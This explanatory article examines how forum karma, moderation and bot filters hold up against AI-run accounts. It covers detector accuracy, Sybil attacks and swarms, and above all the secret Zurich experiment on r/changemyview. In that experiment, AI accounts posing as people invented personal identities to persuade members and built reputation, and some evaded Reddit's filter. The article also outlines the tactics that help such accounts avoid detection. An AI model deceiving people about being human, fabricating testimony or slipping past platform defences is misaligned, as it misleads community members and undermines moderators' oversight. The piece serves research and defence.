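# How community reputation and moderation systems hold up against automated AI participants

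## How do karma, moderation and trust systems work?

Online communities such as Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Overflow let almost anyone open an account and post. They rely on reputation and moderation systems to keep discussions readable, which use votes, scores, filters and human reviewers to determine which contributions people see and which accounts gain influence. The basic designs date from the 1990s and 2000s, when a plausible comment took a person several minutes to write. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce one in seconds, and a program built on such a model can run an account without a person operating it. An *automated participant* is an account whose posts, comments or votes come wholly or mostly from software.

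### One comment's way through a forum

Reddit consists of many communities, called subreddits, each with its own rules and unpaid moderators.

The comment has to pass the site-wide filter, Reddit's own automated system for removing spam and fake accounts. Moderators normally see only that the system removed something. In 2021, a fault showed one moderator the internal reasons for about an hour, and *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) later published them. One entry was for an account 0.06 days old (about an hour and a half) with a score of −1 and four reports against it. It also listed the author's internet provider, email domain, browser and language settings, along with a spam score of 0.73. Most of this information describes the account and the connection, with very little about the comment's wording. Another removal came from a *shadow ban*, which hides an account's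 posts from everyone else without notifying the account holder.

Next, the community's own automatic rules apply. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes AutoModerator, a Reddit tool that checks posts against patterns chosen by moderators, such as a forbidden word, and removes or flags any matches. Pattern matching can't identify what a writer meant, but Reddit has been testing an optional AI tool, Rules Hub, that tries to. According to Android Authority (2026), it assesses whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rules, and moderators decide whether suspected violations go to a person or are removed automatically.

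If the comment survives, readers vote on it, and the votes determine how prominently it appears. Hacker News, a technology forum that the investment firm Y Combinator runs, publishes the core of its method. It divides a post's points by a power of the post's age, roughly

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points}}{\text{age}^{\,k}}$$

where *k* is a positive constant. With *k* = 2, for instance, a comment twice as old needs four times the points to hold its place. User flags, anti-abuse software and moderators' decisions then adjust the order.

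Readers can also report the comment. On Reddit, as Bajpai and Chandrasekharan explain, reported comments go into the same moderation queue as comments caught by AutoModerator and some of those caught by the site-wide filter. A volunteer moderator sees the comment there with its author's name and the number of reports, and approves it, removes it, marks it as spam or locks the thread. The queue often doesn't give enough information, so most of the 110 moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey regularly leave it to read the surrounding conversation or the author's history. A comment that nobody reports and no rule matches never enters the queue, so a moderator will find it only by happening to read the thread.

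Votes change the author's *karma*, a running score that often unlocks privileges. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, calls its version reputation. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) describes it as "a (very) rough measurement of how much the Stack Overflow community trusts you". At that time, users needed 15 points to flag posts, 500 to review posts from newcomers, and 2,000 to edit any question or answer on the site. An author on Stack Overflow loses two points when somebody votes down their question or answer, and a user who votes down an answer loses one, which discourages careless downvoting. On the repair site iFixit, privileges range from commenting at 20 points to deleting a question at 20,000.

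Users of a forum of this kind earn moderation powers when other users rate their contributions well. If the author of our comment collects enough upvotes, they can later flag, edit and downvote other people's comments.

### Four families of design

Karma systems spread the work of sorting posts across all users. Stack Overflow wanted to divide moderation into thousands of tiny tasks that ordinary users could do in passing. The method takes little effort from each user and grows with the community, since more readers bring more votes. Votes measure whether readers liked a post, but not directly whether it is true or who wrote it.

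Volunteer moderation gives authority to a few members. Facebook and TikTok rely mainly on large-scale automated flagging and contracted staff who apply one standard everywhere, whereas a subreddit's moderators can write rules for their own subject and read each case in its context. The moderators are unpaid, and the supply of volunteer labour does not automatically grow with the number of comments.

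In *meta-moderation*, users judge whether earlier moderation decisions were fair. The technology news site Slashdot is the best-known example. iFixit has a limited version, in which members with 100 points can vote on moderator actions.

A *trust network* starts from relationships. Members vouch for one another, the system draws the result as a graph, and it calculates each account's standing from its position there. The aim is that a thousand accounts with no support except one another's should carry little weight, however loudly they agree. Ordinary karma has no such protection built in, because it counts votes without asking how the voters are connected to anyone else. (The mathematics of such graphs is a subject of its own.)

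Real sites mix these designs. Reddit, for example, combines karma with volunteer moderators and a site-wide filter, and its communities often require a minimum karma or account age to post.

### What the designs take for granted

All four families depend on three assumptions that their builders rarely had to state: good contributions take effort, accounts are scarce, and voters judge independently.

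Writing a post used to take effort, which limited how much any one person could post. A careful answer also suggested that the writer cared about the subject, since few people spend twenty minutes answering a question that bores them. Language models remove the limit and make a careful answer an unreliable sign of interest. Checking has not sped up to match, because a moderator still has to work through a fluent technical answer to know whether it is correct. Sites still look for signs that a post took little effort. Reddit, for example, uses how quickly an account tries to write or post as one signal for finding bots, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), but an operator can tell the software to wait.

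New accounts have nearly always been free, but accounts with a history used to be scarce. John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, opened a 2002 paper by quoting the media scholar Judith Donath, who wrote that some claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Keeping up ten personas for a year, each with its own interests and manner, was tedious, and karma thresholds and minimum account ages turned that tedium into a barrier. Language models can do that work, which leaves only the waiting time. Stack Overflow, for example, caps the reputation an account can gain from votes and suggested edits at 200 points a day, so earning 2,000 points from those sources takes at least ten days. That is a sensible limit on how quickly a person with one account can gain standing, but only a short delay for an operator who can leave fifty accounts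 running.

Independence is the least visible of the three assumptions and probably the most important to voting. If 101 readers each judge a comment correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 98% of the time because individual mistakes tend to cancel. If 100 of them copy the other one, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single reader. If all 101 vote independently but one operator adds 20 accounts that always vote the wrong way, the majority of the 121 votes is right only about half the time, even though five in six voters are still honest.

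People broke this assumption long before chatbots by following the crowd or trading votes with friends, and sites learned to look for the pattern. Hacker News's anti-abuse software excludes some votes from karma counts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains why such detection gets harder. Detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence, but accounts run by language models can vary their wording and posting rhythm while pushing the same message. A milder problem may also arise without anyone trying to manipulate votes. If many unconnected people let assistants built on the same model vote for them, those votes are likely to share the model's preferences and blind spots.

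### People with AI tools, AI-run accounts and groups of accounts

Complaints about "AI on the forum" run together several situations that weaken different assumptions and call for different remedies.

In *AI-assisted writing*, a person posts text that a language model has written or edited. The person still runs the account, chooses what to answer and can be embarrassed by a mistake. Communities disagree about whether this is acceptable. Hacker News forbids it, even for comments that an AI has only edited. Other communities often draw the line between generating text and helping with it. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,458 subreddit rules about AI from November 2024 and found that about 54% mentioned generating or creating content, while 16% mentioned editing, assisting or enhancing. If someone writing in a second language uses AI to tidy up a paragraph, the post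 could well be allowed under a rule against generating content but forbidden under a rule against editing.

Accounts run by software are a different case because no person reads the thread before the reply is posted. Such accounts are not always deceptive or even intelligent. Reddit has long had simple bots that post reminders or fix links, so Lloyd and colleagues had to separate bans on bots from bans on AI when they sorted their rules. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes a scheme in which identified or registered automated accounts on Reddit carry an "App" label on their profiles. Accounts that present themselves as people are a harder case. On Hacker News, the moderator who posts as dang has written that generated comments and bots were never allowed, even long before ChatGPT, except for one official account. LessWrong, a forum about rationality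 and AI, has a separate policy heading for posts by autonomous AI agents but in nearly all cases applies the same rules to them as to people who use AI.

In a *Sybil attack*, one operator controls many accounts to gain the influence of many people. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* describes the problem in computer networks, which often store the same file on several machines so that one faulty machine can't destroy it. The copies give no protection if a single attacker poses as all of those machines. Similarly, twenty upvotes are worth more than one only if twenty people cast them. Douceur also pointed out that vouching does not solve the problem by itself, since enough false identities can vouch for further false ones.

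A Sybil attack doesn't require AI. One person with a dozen accounts can mount a small one, and Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016 with human staff. Language models let one operator run more convincing accounts. Schroeder and colleagues use the word *swarm* for AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to the reactions they get, and need little human oversight. They think a single adversary could run thousands of such personas.

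The distinction matters because a remedy for one situation can be useless against another. Verifying that a human runs an account doesn't stop that person from pasting in a chatbot's answer. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would miss a man who types his own propaganda under thirty names. Limiting each person to one account would stop him from using thirty, but he could still let a language model run the one he has.

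### Good content and human company

Communities also want different things from their defences. One aim is to remove bad content, such as spam, abuse, errors and dull filler. Another is to ensure that members are talking to other people.

Machine-written posts are easy to confuse with bad posts, since most of the ones people noticed in the early years were bad. Of the rules that Lloyd and colleagues collected, about 13% cite low quality as a reason and 11% cite low effort. Another 12% object that the content is inauthentic, though this often refers to doctored photographs. Fewer than 1% object that the content is not human; one music community wrote, "We believe Hip hop is human made". More people may object to non-human content than that figure suggests, because many of the rules give no reason, and the researchers suspect that communities mostly write rules where members have already clashed.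 Support groups were less likely than other subreddits to have an AI rule, though one might expect their members to care a great deal about who is answering them.

Hacker News's guidelines say the site "is for conversation between humans". In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future" and said the company's focus was on having a live human behind each account, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit's policy protects human control of accounts but leaves each community to decide whether to allow AI-written text.

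Karma, AutoModerator and the report button mainly serve to filter out bad content. Suppose a language model wrote the same comment and posted it from an account with an ordinary history that no person was operating. The comment is polite, correct and on topic. The site-wide filter detects nothing odd about the connection, the text matches no forbidden pattern, and readers vote it up because it answered their question. Nobody reports it, so no moderator sees it. The system has worked correctly as a content filter, but a community that wanted human company has not got it and hasn't noticed. The account is also a few points closer to the privileges that would let it judge everybody else.

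## How much of Reddit is machine-written, and do voters mark it down?

The best recent estimate, from spring 2026, is that language models were used in writing roughly 2% of Reddit replies and 12% of standalone posts. Voters do not generally mark such text down, at least in comments. Both findings come from researchers outside Reddit. Some collect lists of known bots, and others use software that estimates from the wording whether a person or a language model wrote a text.

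### Lists of known bots

Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" when they meet an automated account, and two ranking sites collect these replies as votes. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, retrieved everything posted by the 3,389 accounts with at least ten such votes. The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and was already falling in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Bot activity meanwhile became concentrated in AutoModerator, which has commented more than 600 million times since 2015.

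This fall doesn't show that automation on Reddit has declined. An account enters the list only after ten votes identify it as a bot, so a bot that passes for a person is never listed. Sun and colleagues also suspect that covert bots often delete their accounts before the tenth vote. The method misses accounts like the AI ones that researchers secretly ran on the debate forum r/changemyview. As language models improve, users will probably recognise fewer AI accounts, so the list could shrink even as the number of these accounts grows.

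### How a detector scores a text

Text detectors analyze only the text of a post, not the account that posted it. Fast-DetectGPT, which was used in the largest study of Reddit, relies on the tendency of language models to choose words that other language models also rate as likely. It uses a small model to calculate how probable each word is given the words before it, then compares the result with the average expected if that model had generated the words.

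Suppose that at some point in a sentence the model gives "the" a probability of 70%, "a" 20% and "my" 10%. The expected log-probability is then about −0.80. A writer who chose "the" scores −0.36, which is 0.45 above expectation, and a writer who chose "my" scores −2.30, which is 1.50 below. The detector adds up these differences over the whole text and divides by the spread that chance alone would produce:

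$$d = \frac{\sum_t \left(\log p(x_t) - \mu_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the word at position $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the log-probability under the model. A high score means that the text follows the model's predictions more closely than human writing usually does. The numerator grows in proportion to the number of words, but the denominator grows only with the square root of that number, so a text four times as long is about twice as easy to tell apart from human writing, and short comments are hard to classify.

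*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported that its tool caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. GPT-4's texts were harder to detect, and catching 89% of them meant wrongly flagging up to 10% of human ones.

Detectors have since become much better on long documents. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models without special training for the task. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents, and Gemini flagged one. But the documents in the full test set averaged 751 words, far longer than most forum comments. At Pangram's standard price of five cents per 100 words, scanning the nine million comments in the largest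 Reddit study would also cost more than a million dollars. Researchers working with samples that big have mostly used free tools.

A detector that makes few errors on one kind of writing may make more on another. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used EditLens, a free detector from Pangram's developers, to study LinkedIn. They also ran it on 109,355 posts published before ChatGPT existed. It labelled 6.56% "AI-generated", and nearly all of those labels must have been wrong. Error rates can also differ between groups of writers. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old detector built for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic, against 1.5% of Reddit posts in general. That gap is small, and a few of the flagged posts may have been machine-written.

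### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about half the comments it flags if few comments are machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 5% of 100,000 comments are machine-written, it catches 4,500 of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 950 of the 95,000 human ones, so about 83% of its flags are right. If only 1% are machine-written, it correctly flags 900 comments and wrongly flags 990, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

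| Machine-written share | Caught | False alarms | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1% | 97% | 0.01% | 970 | 10 | 99% |

The bottom row uses roughly the error rates that Desai and colleagues found on long documents. If a detector could match them on short comments, the problem would nearly disappear, but nobody has shown that one can. With the 6.56% false-alarm rate from LinkedIn, most flags would be wrong even if 5% of comments were machine-written. Stack Overflow and its volunteer moderators disagreed in 2023 partly over how far to trust such flags.

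A detector that is too unreliable to judge one comment can still measure a whole community, provided its error rates are known:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In the 5% case the detector flags 5.45% of all comments, and (5.45 − 1) / (90 − 1) recovers the 5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this correction. The researchers estimate false alarms from web pages captured before 2022, when there was little AI text, and catch rates from labelled test sets, and they let both rates vary with the kind of page. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

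Pew Research Center made the same distinction between totals and individual verdicts after comparing two detectors on web pages in 2026. The detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but because both labeled most pages human, they would have agreed on roughly 90% by chance alone, based on the agreement statistic Pew reports (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61).

### Nine million long comments

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) is the largest count on Reddit. The researchers collected 38 million comments posted between January 2022 and December 2024 in 51 popular subreddits, from r/askscience to r/relationship_advice. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which left about 9 million. They then ran Fast-DetectGPT on these and counted a comment as machine-written only if the estimated probability was 0.99 or higher.

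Under these rules, machine-written text was rare in most communities and months. The highest monthly share was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. r/malefashionadvice reached 7.69% and r/askscience 6.33%, both in July 2023, while r/politics never exceeded 1.28%. r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had very little. In most communities the share began to rise in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and levelled off after September 2023.

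La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative, and for long comments it probably is. Their 0.99 threshold excludes any text that the tool doesn't rate as almost certainly machine-written, including much that a person has edited. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubles the estimated share. Some of the additional comments will be false alarms, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. But the doubling shows how much the estimate depends on the threshold, which the researchers had to choose without labelled Reddit comments to check it against.

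The figures are less clearly a lower bound for Reddit as a whole, because the length rule removed three quarters of the comments and people may write a larger share of the short ones themselves. The r/teenagers results also suggest that the tool may raise false alarms. It flagged comments there even before ChatGPT was released, and when the researchers read some, they found repetitive text without punctuation. They attribute it to earlier, cruder text generators, but teenagers could also have written it, and a detector of predictable wording would be likely to flag repetitive text. In the other communities, the tool flagged almost nothing before November 2022, which is better evidence that false alarms were uncommon there.

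On average, at most about 2% of active users in a month had any flagged comments, and after the initial surge the detector still flagged around a fifth of these users' comments. La Cava and colleagues think a small group relies on AI for much of its writing. That may be right, but a user with five long comments, one of them flagged correctly or incorrectly, would also have a share of one fifth. The detector doesn't distinguish automated accounts from people pasting in a chatbot's answers, so none of these figures measures the number of AI-run accounts on Reddit.

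### Estimates from 2026

The figures of 2% and 12% come from Pangram, which sells AI detection and offers a browser extension that checks posts as people scroll. PPC Land (2026) describes the company's July report on about a million items of 50 words or more from five platforms. Pangram classed 98.1% of Reddit replies as human and 11.6% of top-level posts as containing AI writing. The combined figure for Reddit was 4.4%, the lowest of the five. According to The Decoder, 3% of Reddit items under 250 words were fully AI-generated, compared with 13% of longer ones. After Pangram allowed for length, posts were still about five times as likely as replies to be AI-written.

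The sample consists of what the extension's users scrolled past and agreed to share, as 404 Media also reported. People who install an AI detector are unlikely to be typical readers, and they mostly see what Reddit's ranking shows them, so the sample may differ from what people post. La Cava and colleagues used a different detector and sampling method, so comparing their results with these can't show whether machine-written text has become more common on Reddit.

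Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, measured change over time, but only in relative terms. They wanted to know whether machine-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones in communities that give practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. They compared these with hobby communities such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is less of a substitute, using samples from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They averaged the raw detector scores for each group, without labelling individual posts, and checked whether the average had changed more in the advice communities. A constant bias in the detector, such as one against people writing in a second language, cancels out in this comparison.

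The researchers converted the shift in scores into a share of posts by having four language models write posts to match real titles and measuring how far these scored above human posts. Scores in the advice communities had risen by 0.053 units relative to those in the hobby communities. Posts by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 2.48 units above human ones, which implies that the machine-written share rose about 2.1 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities (0.053 / 2.48). The same calculation gives 3.4 points with the model that was hardest to detect.

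Comments showed no such relative rise. Fast-DetectGPT suggested a fall of 5.7 points, and Binoculars, a second detector that compares the predictions of two language models, suggested almost no change. This is limited evidence about replies, because both detectors had trouble recognizing those written by some models. Ibrahim and Zaki tested them with replies that the four models had written to real Reddit posts. Given a random pair of replies, one machine-written and one human, a useless detector scores the machine-written one higher half the time. Fast-DetectGPT did so 79% of the time for GPT-4o but only 55% to 66% of the time for the other three models. Binoculars did so 94% of the time for GPT-4o and 85% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but was too weak on the remaining two for the researchers to use. A reply from one of those two could have appeared under every post in r/techsupport without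 changing the results much.

The comparison would also miss a rise that happened everywhere. If machine-written comments had increased by five percentage points in both r/legaladvice and r/knitting, the difference between them would still be zero. So the study is reasonable evidence that chatbots, at least those like GPT-4o, did not take over the answers in advice communities in particular, but it cannot measure the share of comments that machines write.

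Its test of the detectors also casts some doubt on the earlier count. La Cava and colleagues also used Fast-DetectGPT, and the levelling-off they found after September 2023 could partly reflect the tool recognising text from newer models less often. Their comments were longer than most of those that Ibrahim and Zaki scored, which should have made detection easier.

### How voters treat machine-written text

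La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of human comments and comments flagged as machine-written, within one subreddit and one month at a time. They used the 102 subreddit-months with at least 50 comments of each kind. For each, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments, each the same size as the set of flagged comments, and tested whether the two sets of scores differed. They counted a difference as consistent if more than half of the tests were statistically significant.

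In 76 of the 102 cases, there was no consistent difference in score. Machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26, the exception being r/worldnews in June 2023. Ten of those 25 cases came from r/relationship_advice and seven from r/teenagers.

The researchers measured the size of each difference with *Cliff's delta*. Across all possible pairs of one machine-written and one human comment, this is the share in which the machine-written comment has the higher score minus the share in which the human one does. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that neither kind tends to score higher. In r/relationship_advice it averaged 0.28. If there were no ties, the machine-written comment would score higher in 64 pairs out of 100. That is a noticeable advantage, but probably overstated, because the researchers calculated it only from samples in which the difference was statistically significant.

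The comparison does not show that readers prefer machine-written comments. La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that the matching was weak, since the comments shared a subreddit and a month but not a topic, a thread or an equally popular author. An early comment in a busy thread can collect hundreds more votes than a better one in a quiet thread. The flagged comments were also longer, averaging 339 words against 265 in the support communities and 419 against 253 in the discussion communities, so readers may have been rewarding length. Some of the r/teenagers months fall before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have written the comments flagged in those months.

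Most comparisons of standalone posts also found no difference in score, but unlike with comments, the consistent differences leaned slightly against machine-written text. Machine-written posts scored lower in eight subreddit-quarters, four of them in r/CryptoCurrency, and higher in six, all in r/AITAH and r/offmychest, where people tell personal stories. La Cava and colleagues suggest that posts get more scrutiny than comments. That is plausible, but it would not explain why machine-written posts scored higher in the storytelling communities.

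Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn study controls for an author's popularity by comparing each post with others by the same person. It covers 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. EditLens rates AI involvement from 0 to 1, and each increase of 0.1 was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. This advantage shrank by 92% once the researchers accounted for features such as length, links and requests to comment or share. AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and on LinkedIn both go with more engagement. Otherwise similar posts got about the same response with or without AI, apart from a small remaining advantage in comments. LinkedIn differs from Reddit, and its reactions and comments can't go below zero as a Reddit score can. Still, the result makes length a likely explanation for at least part of the advantage on Reddit.

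Readers in these studies usually had no label showing what was machine-written. In experiments cited by Wu and colleagues, people judged a message and its sender more harshly when they believed AI had helped write it. Voters may therefore be willing to mark down machine-written comments but fail to recognise them.

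## Can an AI-run account earn a good reputation among people?

An AI-run account can earn a good reputation, at least when it posts rarely and a person checks its comments first. The main evidence is an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum with about 3.8 million members. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there using accounts that posed as ordinary members. The accounts changed people's minds at several times the usual rate, by the forum's own measure, and collected more than 10,000 karma. The researchers knew which comments were AI-written, so their results don't depend on a detector.

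### How the experiment worked

A member of r/changemyview posts an opinion for others to argue against. Every direct reply has to challenge at least part of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with a *delta* (the symbol ∆) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard, according to *Winning Arguments* (2016). Deltas therefore work as a second reputation score alongside karma. They are more specific than upvotes because each one records that someone says they have reconsidered.

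The researchers, who remain anonymous, described their method and results in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the *Generic* condition, language models received only the post. In the *Personalization* condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the *Community Aligned* condition, the reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers trained further on comments that had won deltas.

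A model first discarded any post that required knowledge of events after 2023, because the training data of at least one of the models stopped there. The system then drafted 16 replies to each remaining post, and a language model compared the drafts in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until one was left. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and it went up after a random delay of at least ten minutes, usually around 15.

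The opening step made the task easier because the accounts never had to discuss current news. The experiment began around the 2024 US presidential election, and a model with old information could easily have made a mistake about that week's events that exposed it as an AI.

### Deltas and karma

All three conditions beat the human average.

| Condition | Comments that led to a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
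|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

Regular users here are people who posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. Experts are regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

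Profiling the poster made little or no difference. The confidence intervals suggest groups of about 160 posts each, so the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is only about two deltas. By contrast, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Far Did They Go?*, their analysis of the Zurich comments, that a model's advantage over people in an earlier randomized debate trial shrank when it had no personal information about them. The Zurich experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from profiling, but the accounts clearly didn't need profiling to do well.

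More surprisingly, the Community Aligned condition, which used a model trained on the forum's own winning comments, earned about half as many deltas as ordinary models given only the post. Imitating successful members may have brought the model closer to human performance. But this condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1, so the training may not be the cause.

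Members also voted for the comments. The researchers reported more than 10,000 comment karma in the draft. They wrote on Reddit that the comments had earned over 20,000 upvotes, according to 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The second figure is later and may not subtract downvotes. Only 13 of the accounts lasted beyond the early weeks. If those 13 earned all of the 10,000 karma, they averaged about 770 each, enough to post in a community that requires 500. The researchers give no karma figure for similar comments by people, so it is unclear whether members liked the AI comments more.

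### Several totals for one experiment

Published accounts of the experiment give different totals because they count different things. The percentages in the table come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they dropped the 583 that later disappeared from the forum. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a rate of 7.7%. That is less than half the rate in the two best conditions but nearly three times the human baseline.

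The researchers' draft doesn't explain the gap between 1,061 posts and 1,783 comments. One likely reason is that they wrote it while the experiment was, in their words, "still ongoing", so the accounts may have posted more afterwards. The larger total may also include comments that other members couldn't see because Reddit had shadow-banned the accounts. An archive of the comments, which Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release, supports this second explanation. Jaidka and Ahmed count 33 accounts in it, 20 more than the 13 that survived. Follow-up replies probably explain little of the gap, since the archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads.

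Comments in the published analysis also won deltas at almost three times the rate of those outside it. The 478 posts in the analysis, about 160 in each condition, produced roughly 70 deltas. The remaining 67 or so must have come from the other 1,300 or so comments, a rate of around 5%. Hidden comments could hardly win deltas, and some posts may have disappeared before their authors read the replies.

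It makes sense to exclude posts that were deleted before anyone could respond, but 583 out of 1,061 is a large share. The people whose posts stayed up were probably more willing to talk, and may also award more deltas. That would inflate the AI accounts' success rate relative to the human baseline unless the baseline also excludes deleted posts, and the researchers don't specify whether it does. In the worst case, where none of the 583 excluded posts produced a delta, the accounts would have won about 70 deltas on 1,061 posts, or 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human figure, so the exclusions could account for much of the advantage but not all of it.

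### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The human baseline of 2.7% covers all direct replies to posts, including one-line objections, points already made by others, and replies that arrived after the poster had stopped reading. Suppose a post gets 100 replies, and the poster reads 20 of them and awards three deltas. The success rate is 3% across all replies but 15% among those the poster read. An AI account whose comments were always among those 20 would score 15% even if its arguments were no better than the rest of them.

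Data from the forum suggest that a comment's chance of success depends heavily on whether the original poster answers it. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers about 3.7 million comments on social and political posts there. Original posters awarded deltas to 38,165 of them, about 1%, and answered another 504,550 without awarding one. The success rate among answered comments was therefore 7%. The Zurich researchers don't report the equivalent figure for their accounts, which replied quickly and at some length (the median comment in the archive has 226 words).

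The researchers made two checks that partly address this problem. The advantage remained after they accounted for how soon each comment appeared. They also compared the accounts with individual members, including the experts in the table. People who have earned 30 deltas presumably know how to get a poster's attention, yet the Generic and Personalization conditions outscored at least 96% of them. The accounts were probably among the most persuasive participants on the forum, but "six times as persuasive as people" is still misleading because the human average includes every throwaway reply.

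The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) raises another problem with the comparison, which assumes that nobody else on the forum was using AI to write or improve their arguments. If some members were, part of the human baseline is machine-written too.

A researcher also read every comment and posted it by hand, which the team later cited as a reason it hadn't technically broken the forum's rule against bots. The accounts were still automated participants, since software wrote the text, but the experiment didn't test how they would do unsupervised. The researchers don't say how many replies they rejected, so we can't tell how much the checking helped. The surviving accounts each posted about once a day. If the researchers had to stop one reply in ten, an unsupervised account would have posted something harmful every week or two and might have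 quickly lost its standing.

### Invented people

Many of the comments relied on invented personal experience. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another to be a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third to work at a domestic violence shelter. Other comments, such as one defending Costco's chicken, used no persona.

Jaidka and Ahmed measured how common the personas were by having a language model label every comment in the archive and checking samples of the labels by hand. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession, a nationality, or a history as an immigrant or veteran. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. In earlier studies of human counterarguments on the same forum, most comments made no such claim to authority. The comparison is rough because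 the human comments come from other threads, but the gap is wide.

Readers can check a cited law but not a stranger's memories. On a forum where members use pseudonyms, personal testimony works only because most people don't invent it. The label counts don't show whether the invented stories earned more deltas than the other comments. Still, some of these accounts' reputation probably came from false testimony, so their delta rate doesn't measure only how well language models argue. People can also invent stories, and a dishonest operator would have no reason to stop the software from doing so.

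### Members accepted accounts that Reddit's filter rejected

The researchers wrote that members "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules discouraged members from voicing such suspicions. When the moderators announced the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to explain that Rule 3 would not stop members from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. Members who suspected a bot elsewhere could report it privately, but the researchers would not have seen those reports.

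At least one member, Logan MacGregor, grew suspicious of one of the experiment's accounts. He became a moderator shortly before the experiment came to light, but he was still an ordinary user when he kept running into the account. He said in the Community Signal podcast episode *University of Zurich researchers conducted an AI persuasion experiment* that he first suspected a foreign government's misinformation campaign. The comments didn't fit that theory, but he was sure the account was a bot. He didn't report it, and later said he felt bad about that. Other members may have had similar doubts without saying so. The moderators didn't know about the experiment until the researchers wrote to them on March 17, 2025.

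Reddit's site-wide filter was much harder to get past. The researchers created 34 accounts, and the filter shadow-banned 21 of them.

Reports differ on when the bans happened, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* mentions "some confusion over the order of events". The most specific version comes from the researchers, who first tried to launch 34 accounts and lost 21 within two weeks, according to Ho's Washington Post report, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. 404 Media's report gives no date, only that the bans came "eventually". A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, which fits an early date. So the filter very probably removed all 21 near the start. The other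 13 were still active months later, when the moderators published their names on April 26, 2025.

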